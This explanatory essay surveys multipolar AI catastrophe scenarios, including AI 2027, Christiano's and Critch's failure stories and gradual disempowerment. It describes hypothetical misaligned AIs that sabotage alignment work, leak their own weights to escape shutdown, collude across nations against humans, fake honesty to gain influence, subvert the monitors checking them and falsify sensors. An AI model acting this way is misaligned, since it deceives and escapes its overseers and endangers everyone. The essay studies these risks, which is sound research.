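# Multipolar AI scenarios and the catastrophic risks they emphasize

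## What a multipolar AI scenario assumes

A multipolar AI scenario describes a future in which several developers, companies, states or AI systems have comparable power and none can dominate the others. In a unipolar scenario, one developer, state or AI system gains power over all the rest. People who study catastrophic risks from AI distinguish the two because they expect different dangers from each. The outcome of a unipolar scenario depends almost entirely on who or what gains power, while that of a multipolar scenario depends more on how the powers treat one another and what they do under competitive pressure.

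Unipolar scenarios focus mainly on two dangers. One is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. If the system is capable enough, it might take control for itself. The other is a power grab, in which a person or small group uses AI to take control of a state or the world. Better engineering alone would not prevent a power grab, because the AI may be working exactly as its owners wish. In both cases, the winner needs a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or dominate everyone else. A multipolar scenario assumes that nobody gains such an advantage, at least during the period it describes.

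This assumption does not require actors to have equal power. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes a multipolar world in which AI may well concentrate power to some degree. Bales rules out only an actor who could ignore the united opposition of everybody else. By that standard, even the years of American dominance after the Cold War were multipolar, since other nations and corporations could still check the United States, and a unipolar world would be new in history. Bales also assumes that change stays slow enough for people to keep up, and that no AI agent has boundless, insatiable goals. Those two assumptions often accompany the multipolar one but are separate from it, since someone could expect both many powers and very fast change.

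### Bostrom's distinction

The usual way of distinguishing unipolar from multipolar outcomes comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. He calls the unipolar outcome a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be an AI system, a dictatorship or a democratic world government, so a unipolar future need not be a tyranny. Any other outcome is multipolar. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry by Raemon and Dakara in the Alignment Forum's wiki, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world.

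A multipolar world might arise by itself, or people might aim for it because they think it safer. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's eleventh chapter, describes both possibilities and explains why such a world is harder to forecast than a singleton. Knowing a singleton's goals and abilities is enough to predict much of the outcome, but with many agents one also has to know how they interact, which can produce outcomes that none of them wanted. Bostrom gave multipolar outcomes comparatively little space, much of it on the economics of workers that can be copied like software. The notes name the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the most vocal defender of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

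Which kind is likelier depends heavily on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or longer and fast if it lasts days or less, with a moderate one in between. He analysed its speed with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort spent on making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Past a "crossover" point the AI supplies most of it, and each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one. Bostrom also expected recalcitrance to fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. This is among the most disputed arguments in the book. Katja Grace, who led the reading group, explained the argument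 in *Superintelligence 6* but said she did not think it held.

The speed of takeoff determines how large an advantage a lead in time gives. Suppose that AI capability, on some scale, doubles every *d* months, and that one developer is *L* months ahead of the next. The leader's system is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. If capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader's system about 1.2 times as capable, an advantage that rivals can tolerate and perhaps erase by hiring the leader's staff or stealing its methods. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the system eight times as capable. In an extreme case, the leader finishes its takeoff before anyone else has begun. Slow takeoff and small leads therefore favour an outcome with many powers, while fast takeoff favours a single dominant one.

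Gradual progress favours a multipolar outcome but does not guarantee it. According to a 2020 blog summary of the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that a lead of months could be enough for the leading project to win decisively, and that it might do so even without a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) defends a similar conclusion by analogy with historical cases, against people who thought gradual progress ruled out a single winner.

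### Many developers, many systems, many states

"Many" can refer to different things, and much confusion comes from not distinguishing them. A scenario may have many frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build models at or near the state of the art. It may have many deployed systems, run by many deployers (the firms, agencies and people who use AI, whoever built it). It may also have many states with real power over what happens. A scenario can be multipolar in one of these senses and unipolar in another.

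Whether a world counts as multipolar can depend on which actors are counted. A country with several equally strong frontier developers has a competitive market, and its citizens can choose among models, but it may still look like one power from abroad because its government could merge the developers by law. If one developer sells the same model to thousands of firms in a hundred countries, there are many deployers and states, but every copy of the model comes from the same training, so a hidden flaw in its goals would probably be present in all of them.

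AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a more extreme mixture in a fictional scenario. A misaligned American model called Agent-4, which the US government has ordered shut down, leaks its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) onto the internet. It then contacts political leaders in several dozen countries and offers to help them keep up with the United States. Any government that accepts gains an advanced AI and some nominal independence from Washington, but all those governments would be relying on copies of the same system with the same private aims. The world becomes more multipolar in terms of states, but hardly more so in terms of independent AI systems.

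The relevant count depends on the risk. The risk of a power grab depends on how many separate people and institutions control capable systems and could resist a would-be ruler. Having several systems with different flaws would help against misalignment, but only if the systems do not side with one another against people. The risk of preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later, depends mostly on the number and relative strength of states.

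### *AI 2027* as the unipolar comparison

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed example of a unipolar scenario. It was published in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start out three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. China's leading developer, DeepCent, has far fewer chips but gains ground through nationalization and the theft of an OpenBrain model.

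By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, a research AI that is better than any human at its job but misaligned, and is secretly working to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers notice odd signs. For example, when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to sabotage the work. The safety team wants to suspend the model, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. After the story leaks to the press, a joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide what to do, and the scenario splits into different branches at that decision.

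In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Oversight, meaning people's ability to see what AI systems do, correct them and stop them, continues only as a formality, because older and weaker models do the monitoring with a system that Agent-5 largely designed. Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials. It gains access to the military by warning of Chinese weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. China's system is also misaligned, and the two AIs agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 they arrange a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The public sees the treaty as a diplomatic triumph. In mid-2030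 Consensus-1, which by then controls a vast robot economy, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the private channel through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in outside researchers, and questions the copies separately until they contradict one another. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds a new line of models that reason in readable English. Research slows considerably, because the first of these models accelerates it 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect the American position, the President uses emergency powers to close the AI projects of the five trailing US companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI-relevant computing power from 20% to 50%. The new models lead to a superintelligence that obeys people.

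In this ending, changing the AI's goals requires the approval of a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Some members fantasize about taking over the world, but they hold back partly from conscience and partly from fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The methods for spotting misaligned thoughts would also tend to expose secret loyalties, and every member can read the logs of every other member's conversations with the AI. The remaining checks on power are therefore mostly inside the winning group. Ordinary people do well, with cures for many diseases and a basic income, but this depends on how the committee behaves.

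In both endings, China is more the Americans' reason not to pause than a likely winner. DeepCent is close enough that any American pause looks dangerous. A two-month lead could seem decisive because, at the scenario's pace of 70 times normal, two months would produce almost twelve years of ordinary research on algorithms (though Kokotajlo and colleagues expect diminishing returns). In the race ending, China offers large concessions for a treaty to pause, and the American side refuses because it is ahead. In the slowdown ending, China cannot take the same care with alignment, and its AI betrays the Chinese leadership to the American AI in return for a share of resources in space. A bloodless coup in China follows around 2030, and then a world government under evident American control.

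*AI 2027* therefore ends with a unipolar outcome, but several companies and two great powers compete for most of the story, and their competition motivates nearly every reckless step. It differs from a multipolar scenario by assuming that this competition ends quickly, because AI research accelerates too much for the balance of power to last.

AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed the starting position in the 2026 scenario with the leaked weights. In this version, OpenBrain has two American rivals only one month behind, while DeepCent trails by more than six months. Some effects look good for safety. One rival keeps its model's reasoning readable for longer because it values its reputation for reliability, and the government can use a rival's AI to check Agent-4 for misalignment. But each company also feels that it cannot slow down without losing to the other two, which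 looks bad. The scenario doesn't isolate the effect of the number of developers, because it also has Agent-4 resist its shutdown and makes alignment slightly easier.

### Predictions, warnings and recommendations

A scenario can be a prediction, a warning or a recommendation, and a fair objection to one kind may not apply to another. *AI 2027* is a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their goal is predictive accuracy and that they are not recommending what they describe. Their forecast should therefore be judged against events, with some care about what they predicted. They later clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what people can), and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario also has two endings. They reached the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen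 next, then wrote the slowdown ending to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The slowdown ending is therefore weaker evidence of what they thought likely.

Bales offers a warning. He compares his work to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention and do not have to show that any of them will occur. Showing that things will probably go well does not refute such a warning. A better test is whether each step could happen and whether the steps together would cause the damage. A recommendation should instead be judged by whether the parties could carry it out and whether the result would be good. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, in which the *AI 2027* team proposes what Axios' *First look* (2026) reports as a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Showing that governments are unlikely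 to adopt the proposal unprompted does not count against it.

### The frontier in late 2026

In late 2026 several companies are close together at the frontier. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines results in coding, science, knowledge work and general reasoning into a single Intelligence Index. In November its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* put Anthropic's model first with 65 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and was second when it came out, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon has 61, according to a company slide reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. The order at the top depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own benchmark, which covers fields from chip design to law. The leading Chinese developers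 are some months behind, though the index measures the gap only in points. In late October Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46 when the leading model had 58. It was the best of the models that anyone can download or that developers have promised to make downloadable.

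## Stories of failure with no single culprit

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 and the committee that kept using it are clearly responsible for the disaster. Other writers describe people losing control of the world without any one system, company or government taking it from them. Two much-discussed stories of this kind come from the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch. The two researchers largely agree about what such a failure would look like but disagree about its cause, and therefore about how to prevent it.

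### Christiano's two-part story

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano gives a two-part account of how he thinks AI catastrophe will probably happen. It differs from the usual picture, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

Part I is about measurement. Trial and error is a powerful way to reach goals that people can measure quickly. Someone can use it to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick test separates good answers from bad ones. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than actual crimes, and easier to increase wealth on paper than real control over resources. Machine learning widens this gap by searching a huge number of strategies for whatever raises the measured score.

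Over time, measured success becomes a worse guide to real welfare. Companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces create a false sense of security and suppress complaints. For a while people notice the problems and fix the measures, but the fixes eventually become too complicated for human reasoning. People then automate the fixes too, using systems that also pursue something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they do get richer for a while and the early stages look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Jan Kulveit and colleagues later developed a similar worry under the name "gradual disempowerment".

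Part II is about systems that seek influence. Training tries out many policies (ways of deciding what to do) and keeps those that score well. A policy that aims at influence would also score well if it is sophisticated enough to recognize that good performance brings trust and resources. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such policies. They might be common because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is specific. But training changes policies gradually, and might settle on roughly the right goal before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to score well. Testing could even backfire, because if people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence.

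Influence-seeking AI systems would mostly behave well at first, because they gain influence by being useful. There might be occasional scandals, such as an automated company that takes people's money and disappears. The danger becomes much greater once society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. An influence-seeking system may then do better by preparing for the aftermath of a collapse than by continuing to cooperate. A war or cyberattack could make a few systems fail, which would deepen the crisis and push other systems into situations unlike any in their training. Their failures can be correlated without any conspiracy, because the systems all face the same change in incentives at about the same time.

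Neither part needs a dominant developer. The drift in Part I comes from millions of separate systems each raising its own score, regardless of who built them. The influence-seekers in Part II could emerge from any developer's training runs, and a messy economy gives them more openings than a single laboratory would. Christiano assumes that AI is already widely used. He thinks a fast enough takeoff would make that less likely, in which case the same problems would occur inside one AI lab. Having several developers would help if their systems failed in different ways or at different times. Christiano gives reasons to expect correlated failures but doesn't estimate how strong the correlation would be.

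In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he guessed that alignment failures make the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which includes the chance that people avoid them. If alignment failed as badly as it could, he thought the loss would be close to total.

### An objection from economics

Robin Hanson, the economist who expects multipolar outcomes, replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that economists already have a large literature on this kind of problem. An employer hires an agent who knows and does things the employer can't see. The agent can use this to earn "agency rents", gains beyond normal pay, and the employer gets less of what they wanted. Hanson thinks these losses plausibly grow in proportion to the value of the work. If AI doubles what people get done, they lose about twice as much to their agents and still come out ahead. For Christiano to be right, the losses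 must outgrow the gains so much that people end up worse off. Hanson knows of no support for this in the literature, where models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest rents. He also doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers would be worse off if the advisers were smarter.

Hanson is right that greater intelligence alone does not make an agent ruinous. But an influence-seeking system can collect ordinary rents while it works, then stop doing the job once it has enough power. Most principal-agent models don't describe that situation. Hanson's list of things that make agency harder includes hidden information and agents who coordinate easily, and Christiano's story has plenty of both.

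There is a little evidence that AI agents have such conflicts with their users. A comment under Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their users' objectives in a simple shopping task. Results from two early models cannot show whether the problem grows with ability. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies the economic theory and the common law of agency to today's AI agents, and treats both as robust frameworks for many of the challenges these agents raise.

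### The Production Web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) contains several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or machine is the cause. In the main one, the Production Web, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing companies turn it into management software. The software analyzes a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

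The most automated firms also make deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, construction and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, forming a network that can run without any outside company. One member develops a version of the software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms replace all their human workers with software and robots, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages. Banks run by people are too slow for the network, so it switches to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they would have used to track what the firms were doing.

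It is hard to bring a legal case against any of this, because goods are cheap and plentiful and antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or appeasing them. By the time people are sure that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms then have less and less reason to provide anything for humans. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, dwindle until nobody can survive.

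Critch then retells the story with different actors taking the steps, and every version ends the same way. In one version, the software automates engineers first and managers later. In another, some banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on how the firms' spending will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

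These stories share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, a social process that continues whichever people, firms or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people may lead at different times, so it is also agent-agnostic. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member not to come. Critch suspects that some AI risks are similar, and that aligning or shutting down one company's system would not stop the process.

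A process like this usually has a control loop that puts it back on course after a disturbance, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. In the Production Web, that loop is competition. Firms that automate grow while others shrink, so the average firm becomes more automated regardless of which firm automated first. Another of Critch's examples is a race in which developers drop their safety standards to keep up. He doesn't think all such processes are bad, and he endorses a proposal for market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

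The usual remedy focuses on the agents, trying to give every AI system and company strong preferences against marginalizing humans. Another is to change the control loop itself by trying to reduce the pressure to produce and find more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary.

How convincing the story is depends on how strong its competitive pressures would be. One reader praised Critch's post in a later review but objected that he assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel against automation. A robust process should survive some exceptions like these, but Critch doesn't say how many.

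### Flash wars and flash economies

Critch also gives fast versions of these stories. In a flash war, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation against any attack. One country's system malfunctions and reports a nonexistent attack, and the resulting war kills everyone. In one variant, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, people make the final decision, but they believe the false report and have public instructions to retaliate, so keeping a human in the loop doesn't help much. More reliable sensors would reduce the risk, and so would changing the arrangement in which each side deters threats with bigger threats.

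The flash economy is a Production Web that forms within months. A fictional company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to build organizations that run themselves and trade in a new digital currency. Dozens exist by day 60. By day 150 they have business arrangements with almost every major company, partly because they secretly run news sites that leak true information at useful moments. They build free homes and give away cars and yachts, so hardly anyone wants to stop them. In the second year, three of the organizations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five more every day until its materials run out. If none ran out, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

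Even then no single organization wins, because the three agree to divide Earth and the space above it into sectors. Critch thinks self-copying factories may be more likely with many powers than with one, since competition favours whoever produces fastest.

### Would aligned firms ruin their owners?

In the discussion under Critch's post, Christiano objected that competition explains why the firms produce so much but not why their owners stop benefiting. He argued that an AI aligned with its firm's shareholders would still automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as possible, but it would use the proceeds as the shareholders wished. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. An aligned AI chief executive that saw a disaster coming would also explain this to the board. Christiano concluded that the machines in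 the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

Critch answered that the board would already have given up the chance for that conversation. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects its course. These meetings make the company slow, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board goes ahead because its rivals are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, and they fail to reach an agreement. (Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to take the form of many task-focused services, denies that leaders have to hand over strategy to keep up.)

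Part of this disagreement is about what alignment means. Critch sees it as a matter of degree and warns against treating nearly aligned systems as fully aligned. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This warning holds only if the errors compound and nobody corrects them. Christiano replied that a system that satisfies the board day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. Critch's argument therefore depends on AI that stays aligned only with frequent correction, while Christiano's standard requires AI to remain faithful when nobody is checking.

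They also disagree about how far an actor falls behind if it spends resources on looking after people. Christiano thinks it falls behind very little. Suppose the average actor reinvests 99% of its resources, while one actor reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimates that the second actor's share of the economy falls by only about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If the economy doubles every period, for example, this growth takes a little over 13 periods. The actor then keeps (0.95/0.99)^13.3, or about 58%, of its original share and is more than 5,000 times richer than before.

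This calculation includes what the actor spends on people but leaves out what it loses by waiting for them. A firm that needs human approval for each decision could lose much more than a few percent if its rivals act in seconds. Christiano can reply that a trustworthy AI wouldn't need so many approvals, but then the result again depends on how well the AI is aligned.

Critch tried to show how even a small advantage could spread. In his example, two cultures both care about human values. A subculture that cares only about efficiency grows inside one of them and makes it more productive. The other culture lets a similar subculture grow to keep up. Each change is too small to make leaders negotiate, and the two subcultures end up cooperating with each other better than their host cultures do. Christiano asked for a concrete example of this cooperation. An American manufacturer that freely shares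 its methods with Chinese rivals would lose business, so competition should select against it. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but that doesn't explain why their owners would lose out. This seems to be the weakest part of Critch's case.

Christiano's argument also has a gap. As another commenter pointed out, a company can maximize its share price without benefiting its shareholders. It might poison the places where they live, or destroy a competitor whose shares they also own. An AI that faithfully pursued the share price could do the same kind of harm. Christiano's argument therefore requires AI that is aligned with the owners as people, which takes more than aligning it with the goals companies usually pursue.

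Another commenter argued that governments could stop the process even if companies could not. By the commenter's figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce roughly 40% of the world's output and have an even larger share of the AI industry. The commenter reasoned that honest AI advisers would warn these countries' leaders that they were about to die along with everybody else, and that the countries could slow down and still stay ahead of smaller ones. The commenter accepted that this might change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers. Critch was less confident, putting at least a 10% chance on human extinction this century through a race to the bottom between two or more cultures, and at most about 3% on a unipolar takeover.

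The flash war may be the best example for Critch's view, since it requires neither disloyal AI nor leaders who knowingly take enormous risks. In one version from the same discussion, leaders overestimate how well their AI systems understand war. The systems sincerely recommend automatic retaliation, and the fighting then moves too fast for anyone to intervene. The main objection was that AI capable of running a war should also be able to forecast this outcome. That may well be true, but preventing a flash war would then require AI that is good at judging such risks as well as loyal.

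### A failure that people tried to prevent

In April 2021, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he noted was similar to Critch's. It describes a society that handles AI more competently than he expects, but in which alignment is harder than he expects and the result is worse. AI runs factories, designs weapons and decides where to invest. People stop understanding the details and judge the systems by results.

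In the early failures, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to invent revenue, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city as long as reports from the city still look good. People respond sensibly by penalizing systems for any fraud that comes to light later and by adding cameras, satellites and auditors to check the other auditors. The AI systems learn from this to avoid anything that will ever look bad.

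That works for some time. But machines eventually build the sensors, communications and defences, and people can tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons only by asking another AI. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that one reason is that people may also automate the job of understanding a field well enough to use AI in it. Some AI watchdogs always reassure people and others always raise the alarm, depending on their training, so the warnings become useless. In the end, the machines seize the sensors and make them show perfect results forever, while humans are dead or powerless.

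Christiano says that every machine in this story is individually misaligned. Each one looks for actions that people will later judge to be good, whether or not people actually get what they want. The harm therefore comes from the machines' own aims rather than from accidental interactions among helpful machines. Competition also matters a great deal, because no country can shut everything down alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. People understand enough to do so for much of the story, but both the United States and China keep going.

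One reader who compared the two stories thought that each depends on failures of both alignment and coordination, and that fixing either problem would make both stories much less plausible. Critch agreed. On this reading, the dispute is mainly about where extra research would help most. Christiano favours work on making each AI system faithful to its users, while Critch favours work on how companies and countries can reach agreements.

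Critch's later view depends less on failed bargaining. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he expects companies to gradually automate the industries that together could sustain an economy without humans. He put a 44% probability on this process causing human extinction, with the decisive period between 2030 and 2040 and the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. He expects this outcome because he thinks an increasingly powerful minority of people will be fine with it. Christiano's question about shareholders doesn't arise here, because an AI that faithfully serves owners who don't mind human extinction doesn't protect anyone else. Critch proposes strengthening industries that exist to care for people, such as healthcare, so that powerful businesses keep a commercial interest in human survival.

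## Gradual disempowerment through the economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known paper on the subject, argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system tries to seize power. Like Critch's proposal for healthcare, it starts from the idea that institutions look after people partly because they need them.

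Kulveit and colleagues begin with the claim that economies, governments and other large social systems mostly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks; a company needs staff and customers; and a film needs an audience. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

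The argument depends mostly on the next premise, that if AI does the work, people lose their implicit influence and their explicit controls weaken too. Purchases matter only while people have money, and votes matter partly because a government that ignored them would face strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who might refuse orders. The remaining premises describe what would make this loss worse. Social systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. The systems also depend on one another, so they can drift away from human interests together. People might then be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, or perhaps even to feed themselves.

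Past societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But they still depended on human labour, so people kept some influence, and a society that failed to meet its people's basic needs eventually collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove even these limits.

### The economy

Companies have paid people because they needed workers, and the pay turned those workers into customers whom companies had to satisfy. As AI replaces workers, wages shrink, and ordinary people control a smaller share of spending. Companies then have more reason to produce for one another and for governments, as the firms in Critch's Production Web do. People also lose the jobs in which they decided what to build and where to invest.

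*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how this might happen inside a large office-based company, through what it calls pyramid replacement. Suppose that in 2030 an AI system can do any junior employee's work 20% faster and 10% better, for $10,000 a year. Most companies don't fire anyone at first and simply hire fewer graduates. They later use a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse to lay off junior staff. Better systems then replace the managers until only the top executives remain, and a few boards eventually replace them as well. Nobody has to want this outcome, because a company that keeps its staff loses business to rivals that don't.

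Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the process, and they think robotics is further off than AI that can do office work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people may lose out first to other people with AI assistants, and only later to autonomous AI.

The researcher Tom Davidson objects, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that people who lost their wages would still have income from the companies and machines they own. He expects a few people to become extremely rich, but he doesn't expect everyone else to lose economic power. Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state that enforces property rights. Davidson's objection therefore depends on whether the state would keep protecting people it doesn't need.

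### Culture

Until now, ideas and customs could spread only through people. A culture that made its members unproductive tended to decline, so cultural evolution mostly stayed within limits that kept people alive. AI can now write songs, news and political arguments, and can even be the friend people discuss them with. Ideas that harm people could then keep spreading without healthy, productive people to carry them. Davidson, who disagrees with much of the paper, calls this a great point.

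*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment starts in culture, where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. In its account, distorted values lead to bad politics and then to bad regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and distorts culture further. As evidence, the paper claims that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted elections, but its only citation for this large claim is to a work from 2014.

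Davidson answers that people remain the audience for culture. He argues that as long as they have the money, they decide which culture is profitable, and that those who choose well will visibly do better and attract imitators. Kulveit thinks the influence runs mostly the other way, because culture largely shapes what customers want. He gives the example of people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power, who run anonymous accounts that influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer.

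Another commenter doubted that AI could win people over by the volume of its content. The commenter suggested that 1% of the money spent on AI content might be enough to produce material as engaging as the other 99%, and people could choose the material that supports their interests. This works only if people can tell which material does so, and skilled persuaders would try to make that hard to tell.

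### The state

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so rulers have had to offer them something in return. AI could supply the revenue, the administration and much of the force. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them on laws, draft them and carry them out. Officials might come to see human judgment as inefficient or as a security risk. The state could end up working effectively while citizens have very little influence over it.

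A state's incentives change when it depends on taxes from AI profits. Suppose a government spends $100 on schooling, which adds $400 to the pupils' lifetime wages. At a 30% tax rate, it eventually collects $120, so the schooling pays for itself. Now suppose AI has made human work so much less valuable that the same schooling adds only $40 to wages, and the government collects $12. If it spends the $100 on power lines for data centres instead, and AI profits rise by $400, it still collects $120. The government may keep the schools open because voters or officials care about them, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

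Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, by analogy with the "resource curse" of countries that live on oil and neglect their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also uses the analogy, and describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say. Oil wealth is therefore a better warning about losing political influence than about poverty. Its effects also seem to depend heavily on a country's institutions when the money arrives. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Unlike any oil state, however, a state with advanced AI might not need human soldiers and officials.

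### Why one loss blocks the repair of another

Suppose the citizens of this state want a law that gives every household a fixed share of AI profits. AI companies supply most of the government's revenue, so ministers take their threats to move abroad seriously. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and campaigns. Citizens get much of their news and advice from AI systems that the same companies run. A general strike does the government little harm, and AI surveillance makes a revolt harder to organize. Politics, persuasion and protest could each have repaired the damage once, but they worked partly because others needed people's labour, attention or obedience.

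Davidson asked why, if things start out good, the same connections wouldn't keep them that way. Citizens should be able to use their wealth to defend their political rights and their votes to defend their incomes. The question is fair, because a feedback loop can amplify change in either direction and doesn't explain what starts the change.

The push might come from culture. One of the paper's authors told Davidson that the most worrying possibility was that the idea of handing power to AI as quickly as possible would win out. Davidson accepted that ordinary economic competition could spread this idea even while people were still rich, but he thought the argument was better understood as one about competitive pressure to hand control to misaligned AI.

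### Where competition enters

Competition explains why people give up roles that they would rather keep. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies, governments and media that resist the pressure to replace people to lose out to those that don't. Competition also explains why one country would struggle to solve the problem alone. But the claim that institutions serve people less well once they stop needing them doesn't depend on competition. A company that doesn't need workers has little reason to pay them, whether it is a monopoly or has many rivals.

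The argument would therefore hold even with only one frontier developer, as long as that developer sold its AI to many companies and governments, because those deployers would still compete with one another.

The argument would change if a single state or company controlled the deployers too. A ruler without rivals wouldn't be forced to replace people in jobs and public offices, however inefficient they were, but wouldn't need them either. The intelligence curse fits this unipolar case well. Drago compared advanced AI to coal or oil in an early version of *The Intelligence Curse*, because only very rich actors can develop it and a few of them will control it. Oil can corrupt a state even if it has only one oil company, but pyramid replacement depends on companies having rivals.

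### Whether honest AI advisers would prevent it

Davidson's main objection is that aligned AI systems would warn the people in charge before they lost control, and those people would then have strong reasons to agree to stop. By his count, only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. They deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate.

Davidson accepts that everyone else might lose influence, but he counts that as concentration of power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

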